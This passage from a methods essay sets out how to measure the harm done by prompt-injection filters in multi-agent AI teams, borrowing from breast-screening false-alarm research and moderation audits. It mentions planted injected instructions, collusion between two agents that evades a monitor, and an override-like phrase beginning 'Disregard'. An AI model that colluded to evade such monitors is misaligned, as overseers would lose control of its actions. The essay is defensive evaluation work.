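| Advice to return after six months | 16.6% | 17.8% | 10.3% | 10.5% |
| Advice to have a biopsy | 11.2% | 11.7% | 6.6% | 6.7% |

A single annual examination with tomosynthesis had a 6.8% chance of a false callback. The formula for how small error rates add up gives a 51% chance over ten such examinations, close to the 49.6% in the table. For biopsies, it gives about 9%, which is too low. The formula overestimated the number of stopped tasks in Liu's data, so it can err in either direction.

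Screening every two years instead of every year halves the number of examinations but lowers the chance of a false callback by only about 30%. One reason is that each examination is more likely to produce a false alarm when screening is every two years than when it is annual (8.5% against 6.8% with tomosynthesis). The interval between examinations still affected the chance of a false callback more than the choice of technique did.

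Fewer examinations may also mean later diagnoses, though the evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence that they reduce false alarms. In an earlier cohort from the same consortium, 24.6% of invasive cancers in women in their forties were late-stage among those screened every two years, compared with 21.3% among those screened annually. The gap of 3.3 percentage points could be due to chance, since the margin of error runs from 1.1 points in favour of screening every two years to 7.8 points against it.

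The chance of a false callback also varies widely with breast density. Among women in their forties who had annual tomosynthesis, the ten-year chance was 31.0% for those with almost entirely fatty breasts and 67.3% for those with extremely dense ones. Tomosynthesis reduced false callbacks for most groups, but not measurably for women with extremely dense breasts.

The false-alarm rate also seems to depend heavily on how readily radiologists call women back. *Breast Cancer Incidence After a False-Positive Mammography Result* reports that the chance of a false positive per screening is about 11% in the United States and 2.5% in Europe. Even at the European rate, about one woman in five has at least one false alarm over ten screenings.

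### Women who leave the records, fall ill or die

The women in the study by Ho and colleagues had an average of 3.3 examinations each, so the ten-year figures come from a statistical model. For each round of screening, the model estimates the chance of a first false alarm among women who haven't had one yet. In simplified form, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten rounds is

S₁h₁ + S₂h₂ + … + S₁₀h₁₀

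Here Sᵣ is the share of women who reach round r alive, without breast cancer and without an earlier false alarm, and hᵣ is their chance of a false alarm in that round. Sᵣ excludes women who have died or developed breast cancer because they can have no more false alarms from routine screening. Counting them as still being screened would have made the total too high.

Women who move away or stop attending need different treatment because they could have had further false alarms if they had continued, and their risk may not have been average. Suppose half of all women have a 15% chance of a false alarm per examination and leave after two examinations, while the other half have a 5% chance and attend all ten. The average false alarm rate over all examinations is 6.7%, so the simple formula predicts that 50% of women would have at least one false alarm in ten rounds. If every woman had attended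 all ten, 60% would have had one.

To reduce this error, Ho and colleagues added each woman's number of recorded examinations to their model. This allowed the risk to differ between women with short and long records, and the researchers averaged over both. The correction still relies on the model's estimates for examinations that never took place.

Logs of agent teams can contain the same distortion. If a rule isolates an agent after its first flag, that agent sends no more messages, so the agents that a filter is most likely to flag wrongly contribute the fewest messages to the filter's average false-positive rate.

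### Three grades of harm

Ho and colleagues report three kinds of false alarm separately because their consequences differ. A callback usually means more images within a few weeks. Advice to return after six months means a longer wait, sometimes with further examinations six months and then a year later. A biopsy removes tissue and can cause pain, infection and scarring.

Half of women screened annually with tomosynthesis have a false callback within ten years, but only one in nine is wrongly advised to have a biopsy. The grades of false alarm also affect one another, since Ho and colleagues count the six-month wait as a harm but note that it may spare some women a biopsy.

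A filter's false-positive rate makes no such distinction, and gives a single retry the same importance as permanent isolation.

### Women who don't come back

A false alarm can do further harm if it makes someone avoid the next test. *Association Between False-Positive Results and Return to Screening Mammography* (2024) describes the largest American study of this effect, led by Miglioretti. Her team used records of 3.5 million mammograms from about a million women without breast cancer to check whether each woman had another screening 9 to 30 months later. Earlier researchers had mostly asked women whether they intended to be screened again.

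| Result of the mammogram | Women who returned | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|
| No alarm | 77% | |
| False alarm, more images only | 75% | −1.9 points |
| False alarm, biopsy advised | 67% | −10.0 points |
| False alarm, return after six months advised | 61% | −15.9 points |

Women whom doctors told to come back in six months were even less likely to return to routine screening than women who had biopsies. Winstead reports that the team had expected biopsies to deter the most women. Only 56% of women returned after being told twice in a row to come back in six months. The return rate fell most among Asian and Hispanic women, by 20 to 25 percentage points after the same advice.

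A long period of uncertainty may deter people more than a short, unpleasant procedure does. Another possible explanation is that a woman whom doctors are still monitoring may not need a routine screening, so she could count as lost even though she has regular mammograms.

*Predictors of re-attendance at biennial screening mammography following a false positive referral* covers 13,597 women in the south of the Netherlands who had a false alarm between 2009 and 2019. Of these women, 81.2% came back to the screening programme, or 91.3% counting those who had follow-up mammograms at a clinic. More than half of the apparent dropouts were therefore still having mammograms. If the same is true in the United States, the 16-point gap overstates how many women gave up on mammography.

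The Dutch figures still suggest that the severity and timing of a false alarm matter. The odds of returning were about half as high for women who had an invasive examination as for those who had only more images. They were also about 40% lower when the false alarm came at a woman's first screening than when it came later. But neither study assigned false alarms at random, so the women in each group may have differed in other ways.

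False alarms can also affect people who do return. *Long-term psychosocial consequences of false-positive screening mammography* (2013) describes a Danish study that recruited 454 women with abnormal mammograms and, for each of them, two women with normal results from the same clinic on the same day. All of them received a questionnaire about 12 aspects of their wellbeing five times over three years. Three years after doctors had ruled out cancer, the women with false alarms reported worse effects on all 12 aspects than the women with normal results, and four of the differences were clearly larger than chance would explain. The 12 results came from the same women, so they aren't 12 independent confirmations.

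After a false alarm, an agent might also send fewer messages or stop questioning the majority if the refusal stays in its model's input.

### People with negative results

Missed cases are harder to count than false alarms because doctors rarely examine people whose test was negative. The definitive examination is often too invasive or expensive to give to everybody, according to *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures*, so only some people receive it, which researchers call partial verification. Researchers who calculate error rates from only those people overestimate both the share of cases that the test detects and its false-positive rate.

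Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, show how large the error can be. In their invented example, 500 people are scanned for cancer and 100 have abnormal scans. Of these 100, 75 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5.

Among the people with biopsies, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%, and wrongly flagged 25 of 60 healthy people, or 42%. We can correct these figures by assuming that people with biopsies are typical of everyone with the same scan result. Two thirds of the 100 people with abnormal scans would then have cancer, or about 67, as would one eighth of the 400 with normal scans, or 50. The scan therefore detected only 67 of 117 cancers, or 57%, and its false-positive rate was about 9%, so the biopsy figures overstated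 both rates.

The correction also has a weakness, because each cancer found among the 40 people counts as ten in the whole group, so one more or one fewer changes the estimate by ten. The next table varies only the number of cancers found in the 40 biopsies.

| Cancers found in 40 people with normal scans | Estimated share of cancers detected | Estimated false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 57% | 8.7% |
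| 3 | 69% | 8.3% |
| 1 | 87% | 7.9% |
| 0 | 100% | 7.7% |

Cronin and Vickers cite a published study of a test for the virus that causes cervical cancer. The test's corrected detection rate was 100%, but a single missed case would have lowered it to 70%. In their simulations, a screening study of 5,000 people in which 10% had the definitive examination was about as precise as a study of 100 people who all had it.

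The last column barely changes, because a few missed cancers make little difference to the number of healthy people. Similarly, reviewers can estimate a filter's false-positive rate quite well by reading a modest random sample of the messages it let through and a sample of those it blocked. They will learn much less about the attacks it missed.

In the example of 10,000 messages, the filter lets 9,415 through, and only 10 of those are harmful. If reviewers read 500 of them at random, there is a 58% chance that they will find no harmful messages and conclude that the filter catches everything. If they find one, they will estimate the detection rate at 83%, and if they find two, at 70%, while the true rate is 90%. In every case, they will correctly estimate the false-positive rate at about 5%.

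Screening researchers often have no biopsies for people without an alarm, so they wait to see who falls ill. They then judge people with and without an alarm by different reference standards, and *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* warns that the error this causes can go in either direction. A missed tumour may count as a correct negative if it grows slowly enough. Some false alarms may also have had a real basis, since women who have had one are more likely than other women to develop breast cancer in the next ten years. Waiting may not reveal missed attacks on a team of agents, because the run can end before they do visible harm.

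### A trial that reports both errors

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report a Swedish trial that measured missed cancers and false alarms in the same women. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other group, an AI system determined whether one or two radiologists should read each mammogram and helped them spot suspicious areas.

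The researchers then counted interval cancers, which are cancers that screening didn't find but doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years of the last one.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers that screening detected | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False-positive rate | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

From the first row alone, readers might suspect that radiologists with AI simply called more women back. The second row rules that out, and its margin of error is only about a tenth of a point for each group. When Anthropic announced in August that its stricter check missed fewer attacks, it gave no comparable second figure.

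The evidence on interval cancers is weaker. The AI group had 12% fewer, but the margin of error ranges from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI-supported reading if they could rule out an increase of 20% or more, which they did. The trial therefore shows that AI-supported reading didn't lead to many more interval cancers, but it doesn't show that it prevented any.

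The figures also show that partial verification affects even a large randomised trial. If the cancers in the first row are those found by screening plus the interval cancers, there were about 8.0 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 6.7 in the comparison group. Random assignment should have given both groups nearly the same number of tumours. The comparison group therefore probably had tumours that had not yet been found, which would make its true detection rate lower than 73.8%. Some of the additional tumours in the AI group may never have caused harm.

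An experimenter who plants the attacks on a team of agents avoids part of this problem, because they can count a missed attack even if it does no visible harm.

### Weighing false alarms against detected harm

Equal false-positive rates make the Swedish comparison easy, but one option often catches more harm and also raises more false alarms. In 2006, Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced decision curve analysis for such cases. Its central measure is net benefit:

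net benefit = true positives / n − w × false positives / n

Here n is the number of people tested, and w is the harm of one false positive divided by the benefit of one true positive. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) compares w to the exchange rate used to convert an importer's costs into the currency of its income.

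They derive w from the lowest risk at which a doctor would act. Suppose a doctor would do at most ten biopsies to find one dangerous prostate cancer. The doctor accepts nine unnecessary biopsies for each cancer found, so w is 1/9. In general, if the doctor acts at a risk of p or more, w = p / (1 − p).

Their example concerns men with a raised level of PSA, a protein in the blood that can indicate prostate cancer. One in ten of these men has a dangerous cancer. A second test detects 40% of these cancers and has a false-positive rate of 10%, so among 1,000 men it gives 40 true positives and 90 false ones. With w = 1/9, the net benefit is 40 − 10 = 30 cancers per 1,000 men, which is equivalent to finding 30 cancers with no unnecessary biopsies. Biopsying every man finds all 100 cancers but has a net benefit of zero, because the 900 unnecessary biopsies offset the benefit of finding them.

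A doctor who would act at a risk of 5% reaches the opposite conclusion, because the weight is then 1/19 and the net benefit is about 35 for the test and 53 for a biopsy on every man. The test's error rates are the same for both doctors, so no study of its accuracy could settle their disagreement.

In the example of 10,000 messages, the filter stops 90 harmful messages and blocks 495 harmless ones. Its net benefit is positive only if w is below 90/495, or about 18%, which means that blocking a harmless message does less than 18% of the harm that stopping a harmful one prevents. If only 0.1% of messages were harmful instead of 1%, the limit would fall to about 1.8%.

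That calculation compares the filter with using no filter. A developer could also use the looser version, which stops 80 harmful messages and blocks 99 harmless ones, or block everything. The table gives the net benefit of each option in harmful messages stopped per 10,000.

| Cost of a blocked harmless message (w) | Strict filter | Looser filter | Block everything | No filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
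| 1% | 85 | 79 | 1 | 0 |
| 5% | 65 | 75 | −395 | 0 |
| 20% | −9 | 60 | −1,880 | 0 |
| 100% | −405 | −19 | −9,800 | 0 |

The strict filter beats the looser one only if w is below 2.5%. Between 2.5% and 18%, it is overcautious but still better than no filter, so a developer who compared it only with an unprotected team would miss that the looser filter is better.

Choosing w is a value judgement, which the formula can obscure. Vickers and colleagues accept that doctors and patients weigh the two harms differently, so they plot net benefit over a range of reasonable weights and recommend an option if it does best throughout that range. In the message example, the looser filter does best for every weight from 2.5% to about 81%, so people who disagree over whether w is 5% or 50% can still agree on the filter. In the Swedish trial, AI-supported reading found more cancers with no more false alarms,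 so it does better at any weight if the additional cancers were worth finding.

Choosing the range is also a value judgement, but people can agree on a range more easily than on a single number. Vickers and colleagues stop their prostate curve at a risk of 20% because they think it unreasonable to demand a higher risk before accepting a biopsy. A developer who chooses the strict filter over the looser one without stating a weight still makes a value judgement, because that choice makes sense only if w is below 2.5%.

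Blocking every message that scores above p works only if the filter's scores are accurate probabilities. Vickers and colleagues point out that dividing every patient's predicted risk by ten would leave the ranking of patients unchanged, but a man with a 40% risk would be told it was 4% and might refuse a biopsy. A filter's scores can also be too high. DeBERTa gave many of Shire and Kim's harmless prompts a score of at least 0.9.

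Running a test is a burden even when it raises no alarm. To account for this, Vickers and colleagues suggest asking for the most people one would test with a perfect test to find one case, and subtracting the reciprocal of that number from the net benefit. If a developer would run a perfect filter on at most 1,000 messages to stop one attack, the burden of checking 10,000 messages equals the benefit of stopping ten attacks. At w = 5%, this lowers the strict filter's net benefit from 65 to 55.

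Giving all false alarms the same weight is harder to defend, because it ignores the different degrees of harm that screening researchers distinguish. Suppose 485 of the 495 false alarms each lead to a retry that does 1% as much harm as an attack, and the other ten each permanently isolate an honest agent, which does as much harm as five attacks. The total harm is then equal to about 55 attacks, so the strict filter still does more good than harm. But the ten isolations account for more than 90% of the total, although they are only 2% of the false alarms.

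## Comparing the two traditions and designing a measurement

Moderation researchers and screening researchers both study false alarms, but they start from different records, so each group measures losses that the other misses.

| | Moderation research | Medical screening |
|---|---|---|
| Unit counted | A post, or a decision to remove one | An examination, or a person screened repeatedly |
| Reference standard | A law or a platform's rules, as experts read them | A biopsy, or a diagnosis within a set time |
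| Usual denominator | Removed posts | Everyone without the disease |
| Items nobody flagged | Mostly unchecked | Rarely examined, but followed for a year or more |
| Repeated exposure | Rarely counted | Chance of at least one false alarm in ten years |
| Later harm | Posts that people stop writing | Biopsies, worry and missed screenings |
| Loss of variety | Change in the whole discussion | No counterpart |

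Screening researchers count everyone they test, so they can calculate a false-positive rate, whereas auditors who see only removed posts can calculate only a false-discovery share. Screening researchers also follow the same people for years, so they learn how false alarms accumulate and how much harm each kind does. An experimenter can do the same with a team of agents by logging every message, including those the filter passes, and following each agent to the end of the run. The log should record whether each false alarm led to a retry, a quarantine or permanent isolation, so that readers can weigh these harms against the attacks the filter stopped.

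Moderation research has more to offer where people disagree about what is harmful. No test can settle whether a post is hateful in the way a biopsy settles most questions about a tumour. *Safety-Flag* (2026) combines seven public test sets for moderation models and reports results for each separately because each reflects its makers' policy. Reviewers of the bridge team's blocked messages could likewise judge every message twice, by the filter's written rule and by the harm the message would have done, and publish both figures.

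Moderation researchers also examine the discussion that remains, because removing a post changes what everyone else reads and answers, whereas calling back one healthy woman takes nothing away from the other women. They also look for unequal losses, which an average can hide.

Both traditions are weakest in the row on items that nobody flagged. In *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), three researchers at Meta, work out what a platform can learn about its mistakes from existing records. Suppose it made a million removals and reversed 47,000 of them on appeal. If those reversals were justified, at least 4.7% of the removals were wrong. The platform has therefore missed a target of 3% unless more than 36% of the reversals were unjustified. User reports similarly give a minimum for the number of violations the system missed. If the platform later removed 140,000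 posts that its system had wrongly left up, the system caught at most 88% of the violations.

These figures, like the lower limit calculated earlier from appeals, hold however few people complain. An agent team's log of successful protests would give the same kind of lower limit. But such records can never show that a filter works well, and a platform can make its record look better by granting fewer appeals. An experimenter who wants an estimate instead of a limit has to sample messages or repeat runs.

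### Where both analogies fail

Wang (2025) points out in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that a language model can answer the same question afresh as often as a researcher likes, whereas people can't forget their earlier thoughts and doctors can't undo a treatment. An experimenter can therefore observe the outcome of the same task both with and without the filter. Screening researchers have to compare different groups of women, because they can't screen the same woman twice from the same starting point, once with a false alarm and once without. Moderation auditors usually have no unmoderated version of the debate to use as a comparison.

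The repetition isn't exact, however. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested coding agents in twelve set-ups, running each set-up ten times on 500 tasks. The best and worst scores within a set-up differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and setting the model's randomness to zero didn't remove the variation. In one pair of runs, the agent's reasoning was identical for the first 93 tokens (words or pieces of words). One run then continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". In the first run, the agent searched a single file and put its patch in the wrong place, while in the second it searched the whole directory and solved the task.

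If a slight change of phrasing can do that, blocking a message can change every later message in the run. For the same reason, one failed run with the filter and one successful run without it provide very little evidence about the filter's effect.

Breast-screening researchers can mostly treat women as separate cases, because one woman's callback hardly affects another's mammogram. Agents, however, read and answer each other. If an experimenter blocked a random half of the messages in a run, the blocked and unblocked halves would already have influenced each other, so the experimenter has to assign and compare whole runs instead. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) adds a statistical reason for using whole runs, since treating dependent errors as independent makes results look more certain than they are.

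Two further differences limit the medical analogy in particular. Attackers study filters to escape detection, which has no parallel in tumour screening. Three years of worry are also a harm in themselves, whereas collateral damage, as defined here, includes an agent's isolation only to the extent that the team and its users lose something by it.

### Clean runs with the filter on and off

For the five-agent bridge team, the experimenter needs questions with known answers, open questions on which reasonable people disagree, and five kinds of run.

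| Run | Attack | Treatment of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | None | The filter records what it would block but lets everything through |
| Filtered | None | The filter blocks what it flags |
| Random removal | None | The experimenter removes equally many messages at random |
| Attacked | Planted | One version with the filter and one without |
| Ideal defence | Planted | The experimenter deletes exactly the planted content |

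The team starts each question with the same documents, models and instructions. The experimenter does the unfiltered run first and saves the state of the whole team whenever the filter flags a message. If the filter flags no messages, it would not have affected the run, so the experimenter treats the filtered run as identical and skips it. Otherwise, the experimenter returns to the first saved state, blocks the flagged message and lets the team continue with the filter on.

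Branching removes a lot of noise. With it, Bhowmik's nine-point change under a defence that never fired could not have occurred, because both conditions would have used the same run. The method works only if the filter's sole effect on the team is to block messages. Testing a filter that also slows the team down or adds a warning to every prompt requires complete, separate runs.

After the two versions branch, the experimenter can give both the same random seed, the number that determines a model's chance choices. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) compared language models this way in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* and needed up to 75% fewer samples to reach the same conclusions. The method reduces the number of samples most when the two systems behave alike. In a test of a filter, the reduction should therefore shrink as the messages that agents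 read in the two versions diverge.

*ORBIT* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) is a recent example of paired clean runs, though without branching. Teams of agents repaired faults in real software, and the teams using each defence worked on the same 50 task instances as the undefended team. One defence, which had a separate model summarise every tool output before the main agent could read it, lowered the share of faults repaired by 9.2 percentage points (95% interval 4.5 to 14.0). Another, a monitor that judged each action, wrongly blocked at least one action in 28% of the tasks, but the agents tried other approaches and the share of faults repaired fell by only 3.5 percentage points.

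Hagag and colleagues rightly observe that they could not have found this difference from the false alarms alone or the task results alone. They describe performance under the monitor as statistically unchanged, but the interval for the monitor runs from a loss of 9 points to a gain of 2, so the monitor could lower performance about as much as the summaries do.

The random-removal runs show how much of a loss comes from having fewer messages. They are worth doing in two ways, once removing messages from the whole team and once removing the same number from the finder alone. Suppose the first lowers the score by one point, the second lowers it by three, and the filter also lowers it by three. The filter's damage then comes from how many of the finder's messages it removes, not which ones. A developer could fix that without retraining the filter, by exempting the finder or giving it a second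 route.

Experimenters should also test the experiment itself. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses several checks that would work well here. One compares a system with itself, which should show no effect. Another introduces a change with a known effect. For the bridge team, that could be a filter that deletes every document the finder forwards. If the experiment detects no loss even then, it is too insensitive to show that any other filter causes no loss. The researcher also decides in advance how small an effect must be to count as none.

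### Attacked runs and the ideal defence

In the attacked runs, the experimenter hides instructions in some of the finder's documents and compares the filter with the ideal defence. As in the earlier example, the experimenter then adds a run that deletes only the harmful content the filter caught, to separate the effect of missed attacks from that of collateral damage.

The plan needs to include more than one kind of attack. In Hagag and colleagues' experiments, the monitor cut the success rate of a single compromised agent from 72% to 12%, but two agents working together succeeded in 30% of runs with or without it. A developer who tested only the first attack would greatly overstate how much protection the monitor provided in return for its false alarms.

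Attacks of the second kind also make the ideal defence harder to define. If two agents each contribute half of a hidden flaw, neither half is harmful by itself, and deleting either one stops the attack. The experimenter has to decide beforehand which half the ideal defence deletes, preferably the one whose deletion removes less useful work.

### Replaying a blocked message

Paired runs measure the total loss but don't identify which blocked messages caused it. To find those messages, the experimenter restarts a run from just before a message was blocked, delivering it in one set of continuations and withholding it in another. The difference in the team's results between the two sets estimates vᵢ, the value of message i in the earlier formula for expected loss.

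Suppose the experimenter does this with the correction notice, and the team gives the right answer in 43 of 50 continuations with the notice and 4 of 50 without it. The notice then raised the success rate by 78 percentage points. For a blocked message in which the checker merely confirmed a page number, the figures might be 41 and 40. With 50 continuations of each kind, the margin of error can reach 20 points, so replay will identify the few messages that decided a run's outcome but not those that helped a little.

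Computer scientists have developed similar methods to identify which step made an agent fail. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) defines the decisive step as the earliest one whose correction turns a failure into a success when the rest of the run plays out again. This definition requires knowing the ideal action at every step. Replaying a run to test a block doesn't, because the alternative to blocking a message is to deliver it.

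In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) has the agent remake a decision many times, rather than substituting an ideal action, and observes how the outcomes change. Remaking an early decision also means remaking all the later ones, so an irrelevant early step can seem important. Shah therefore looks for the latest step at which a fresh decision still changes the outcome, and treats the run as committed to its outcome after that step.

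The same idea can show how long a quarantine may last before lifting it no longer helps. The experimenter delivers the blocked notice immediately in some continuations, one round later in others, and just before the vote in the rest. If the notice rescues the answer when delivered in round two but not in round three, a quarantine that lasts until round three does as much damage in this run as permanent isolation.

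Two blocked messages can also have the same effect. Suppose the finder sends the correction notice, an inspector later sends an email that repeats the limit, and the filter blocks both. Delivering either one would correct the answer, so each seems to deserve full credit, yet neither seems to matter if we start from the unfiltered run and block only one. Shah uses the Shapley value, which adds the items in every possible order and averages what each contributes. Here it gives each message half the credit. In an artificial test with a known answer, where the outcome was bad only if two steps both went wrong, Shah's estimates for the two steps were 0.44 and 0.45 out of a total of 0.91.

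Replay needs simulated tools. If the writer emailed the town during the first run, restoring the saved state won't unsend the email, and a second continuation will send another. Shah excludes tools with real side effects for this reason.

### Reviewing messages the filter let through

Outside the laboratory there are no planted attacks to count, so people have to judge real messages. Suppose the filter has blocked 585 of 10,000 messages. Reviewers read 100 of the blocked messages, chosen at random, and find 85 harmless. They also read 500 of the 9,415 messages that passed and find one harmful.

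| | Blocked | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | 585 | 9,415 |
| Estimated harmless | 585 × 85/100 ≈ 497 | 9,415 × 499/500 ≈ 9,396 |
| Estimated harmful | 585 × 15/100 ≈ 88 | 9,415 × 1/500 ≈ 19 |

The estimated false-positive rate is 497 / (497 + 9,396), or about 5%. This rate could not be estimated from the blocked messages alone. Reviewers would have found 85% of the 585 blocked messages harmless regardless of how many messages were sent, but the false-positive rate would have been about 55% with 1,000 messages in total and about 0.5% with 100,000.

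The estimated detection rate is 88 / (88 + 19), or 82%, but it depends on a single message. One harmful message in 500 is compatible with a true share of about 0.005% to 1.1%, or from at most one missed attack to about 105. The detection rate could therefore be as low as 46% or as high as 99%. The same uncertainty changes the false-positive rate by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Most of the uncertainty in the false-positive rate comes from the 100 blocked messages, which put it between roughly 4.5% and 5.4%.

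Reviewers can improve the detection estimate by reading more of the messages that the filter nearly blocked. If 415 of the passed messages scored just below the threshold, reviewers could read all 415 and only 85 of the other 9,000. Each attack found among the 415 would then count once in the estimate instead of nineteen times, but each attack found among the 85 would count more than a hundred times. This plan therefore improves the estimate only if most of the missed attacks score near the threshold. Messages from attackers who have learned to evade the filter may score far below it.

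### Learning from messages that nobody received

Reading a blocked message may reveal whether it was harmful, but not what the team would have done with it. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, in which a decision determines which outcomes are observed. For example, a bank never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid the loan.

Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) show in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* how badly a model can go wrong when it learns only from the visible cases. They trained three models on electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) from patients whose coronary arteries had been examined by catheter. The models learned to predict which of these patients then received a stent or bypass. Among patients like these, the models ranked someone who needed a stent or bypass above someone who didn't in 74% to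 77% of pairs. Among patients whom doctors had not tested, the models ranked someone who suffered a serious cardiac event within 30 days above someone who didn't in only 38% to 48% of pairs, below the 50% expected from chance.

The researchers had to use a different outcome for the untested patients, so the two sets of figures aren't strictly comparable. But the researchers also describe a mechanism that explains the reversal. When a patient's recording looks normal, doctors order the catheter examination mainly if something else worries them, such as the symptoms or a blood test. Normal recordings in the training data therefore came unusually often from patients with hidden disease, and a model can learn to treat a normal recording as a sign of disease.

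A filter could make the same mistake. If reviewers read ordinary-looking messages only when another agent has complained about them, many of the ones they read will be harmful. A filter trained on those reviews may then start to treat ordinary wording as a sign of harm.

No training method helps with a kind of message that the filter always blocks. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) describes this problem for human decisions, where cases that experts always reject never appear in the labelled data, so a model can only extrapolate to them. If the bridge team's filter blocks everything that begins with "Disregard", its developer will never learn from live traffic what a correction notice is worth. The agents may also change how they write in response to the filter. If they do, a developer who retrains only on accepted cases can end up with a model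 arbitrarily far from the right one, according to *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026).

One remedy is to let a few flagged items through at random. The payments company Stripe blocks transactions that look fraudulent, so it can't see whether they really were. In *Counterfactual evaluation of machine learning models*, Manapat proposes adding randomness to such decisions, to evaluate the current model correctly and to collect unbiased training data for the next one. If a filter released a random 5% of the 585 flagged messages, about 29 would get through, and each would stand for 20. If three of those improved the team's answer, the estimate for all 585 would be 60.

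The drawback is that about four of the 29 would be attacks. In the simulated chemistry laboratory, a little under a quarter of undefended attacks ended in an explosion. At that rate, random release would cause about one explosion per 10,000 messages, which nobody should accept to measure a filter. A team that sorts holiday photographs could easily accept four attacks if it can restore deleted files.

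Attackers can also exploit random release. If the filter draws a new random number for every message, an attacker who sends the same instruction 14 times has a 51% chance of getting at least one copy through. The filter should therefore decide once for each sender or each text and keep to that decision.

A sensible rule is to release blocked messages at random only where the receiving agent can do nothing irreversible, and never where one harmful message could cause a disaster. The developer then learns nothing from live traffic about the most dangerous messages and has to study them in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system with simulated tools. There the experimenter can deliver every blocked message instead of a random sample and watch what happens, although simulated tools may not react as real ones would.

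Developers who don't want to deliberately release blocked messages may be able to use existing differences between filters. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) studies cases handled by several decision-makers with different habits. If a company runs a strict filter on some teams and a looser one on others, the looser filter will let through messages that the strict one would have blocked. This helps only if both filters receive similar messages, and developers still learn nothing about messages that both would block.

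### How many tasks the comparison needs

Suppose the bridge team solves 80% of its tasks without the filter, and the experimenter wants to detect a fall to 77%. The usual convention is to accept a 5% risk of reporting a difference that doesn't exist and to demand an 80% chance of finding a real one, called 80% power. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of tasks that, in its simplest form, is

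n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / d²

Here d is the difference to detect, 0.03, and V measures how much the results vary. The two numbers in brackets come from the 5% and 80% requirements.

With separate tasks for each condition, V = 0.80 × 0.20 + 0.77 × 0.23 = 0.3371, and the experimenter needs about 2,940 tasks per condition. If both conditions use the same tasks, only tasks whose results differ between conditions contribute to the measured difference. Suppose the filter turns 6% of tasks from right to wrong and 3% from wrong to right. Then V = 0.06 + 0.03 − 0.03² = 0.0891, and about 780 tasks are enough. The total number of runs falls from about 5,880 to about 1,560.

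The saving depends on how often the two conditions agree, as *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) explains for language models in general. If 12% of tasks succeed only without the filter and 9% succeed only with it, the net loss is still three points, but the experimenter needs about 1,820 tasks. Branching from saved states helps because a run in which the filter flags nothing has the same result in both conditions. A pilot study of a few hundred tasks should give rough estimates of the two percentages.

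Repeating each task and averaging the results also reduces V. Wang found that, in paired comparisons, chance differences between a model's answers to the same question are usually larger than the differences between questions. If chance accounts for two thirds of V for the bridge team, running every task four times in each condition would halve V, and about 390 tasks would be enough. But that takes about 3,110 runs instead of 1,560, so repetition makes sense when good tasks are scarcer than computing power.

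Repetition can't replace a varied set of tasks, though. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a two-point difference on their 500 tasks takes about nine complete runs of each system. The calculation covers only chance variation between runs, so it supports conclusions about those 500 tasks but not about others like them. Results are also less precise when tasks are related. Miller found that the standard error on one reading test tripled after allowing for many questions sharing a passage. If ten questions about one bridge are related to the same degree, the experimenter could need nine times as many tasks as a formula that treats them as independent suggests.

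### A one-page report of results

The following invented results show how a developer could present the bridge team's three losses on one page. The clean runs use 780 questions with known answers and a separate set of open questions. On 78 of the 780, a minority of agents started with the right answer. Brackets show 95% intervals.

| Result | Filter off | Random removal | Filter on | Effect of the filter |
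|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean tasks solved | 80.0% | 79.2% | 76.9% | −3.1 points (−5.2 to −1.0) |
| Positions per open question | 3.0 | 2.9 | 2.4 | −0.6 (−0.8 to −0.4) |
| Minority-correct answers that reached the final stage | 60% | 58% | 35% | −26 points (−38 to −14) |
| Attacked tasks solved (ideal defence: 82%) | 60% | not run | 70% | +10 points (+7 to +13) |

| Errors in ordinary traffic | Estimate | Basis |
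|---|---|---|
| Harmless messages blocked, whole team | 5% (4.5% to 5.4%) | 100 blocked and 500 passed messages |
| Harmless messages blocked, finder only | 17% (15% to 18%) | 100 more of the finder's blocked messages |
| Harmful messages caught | 82% (46% to 99%) | One missed message |
| Blocked messages that changed the answer | 10% (4% to 21%) | 6 of 60 replayed blocks |

Below the tables, the developer would list the filter and model versions, the filter's threshold, the rule reviewers used to judge harm, the sampling method, and how large a loss counts as negligible. Agarwal and colleagues recommend a similar record for platforms, so that an outsider can reconstruct the result. They also want analysts to distinguish a check that found no problem from one that had little chance of finding one. By that standard, the detection rate in the second table is uninformative, and a developer should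 say so instead of printing 82% by itself.

Combining the three losses into one score, for example by averaging the share of each quantity that survives the filter, would hide which loss was largest. The bridge team keeps 96% of its solved tasks, 80% of its positions and 57% of its minority-correct answers, so its average is 78%. A filter that kept 57% of the solved tasks, 96% of the positions and 80% of the minority-correct answers would get the same score, even though the team would fail 43% of the tasks it used to solve.

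A combined score can also count the same event several times. One blocked correction notice may cause a wrong answer, remove a position and silence a minority that was right. Replay can trace all three losses to that message, but readers can't tell from an average that the losses have one cause and perhaps one remedy.
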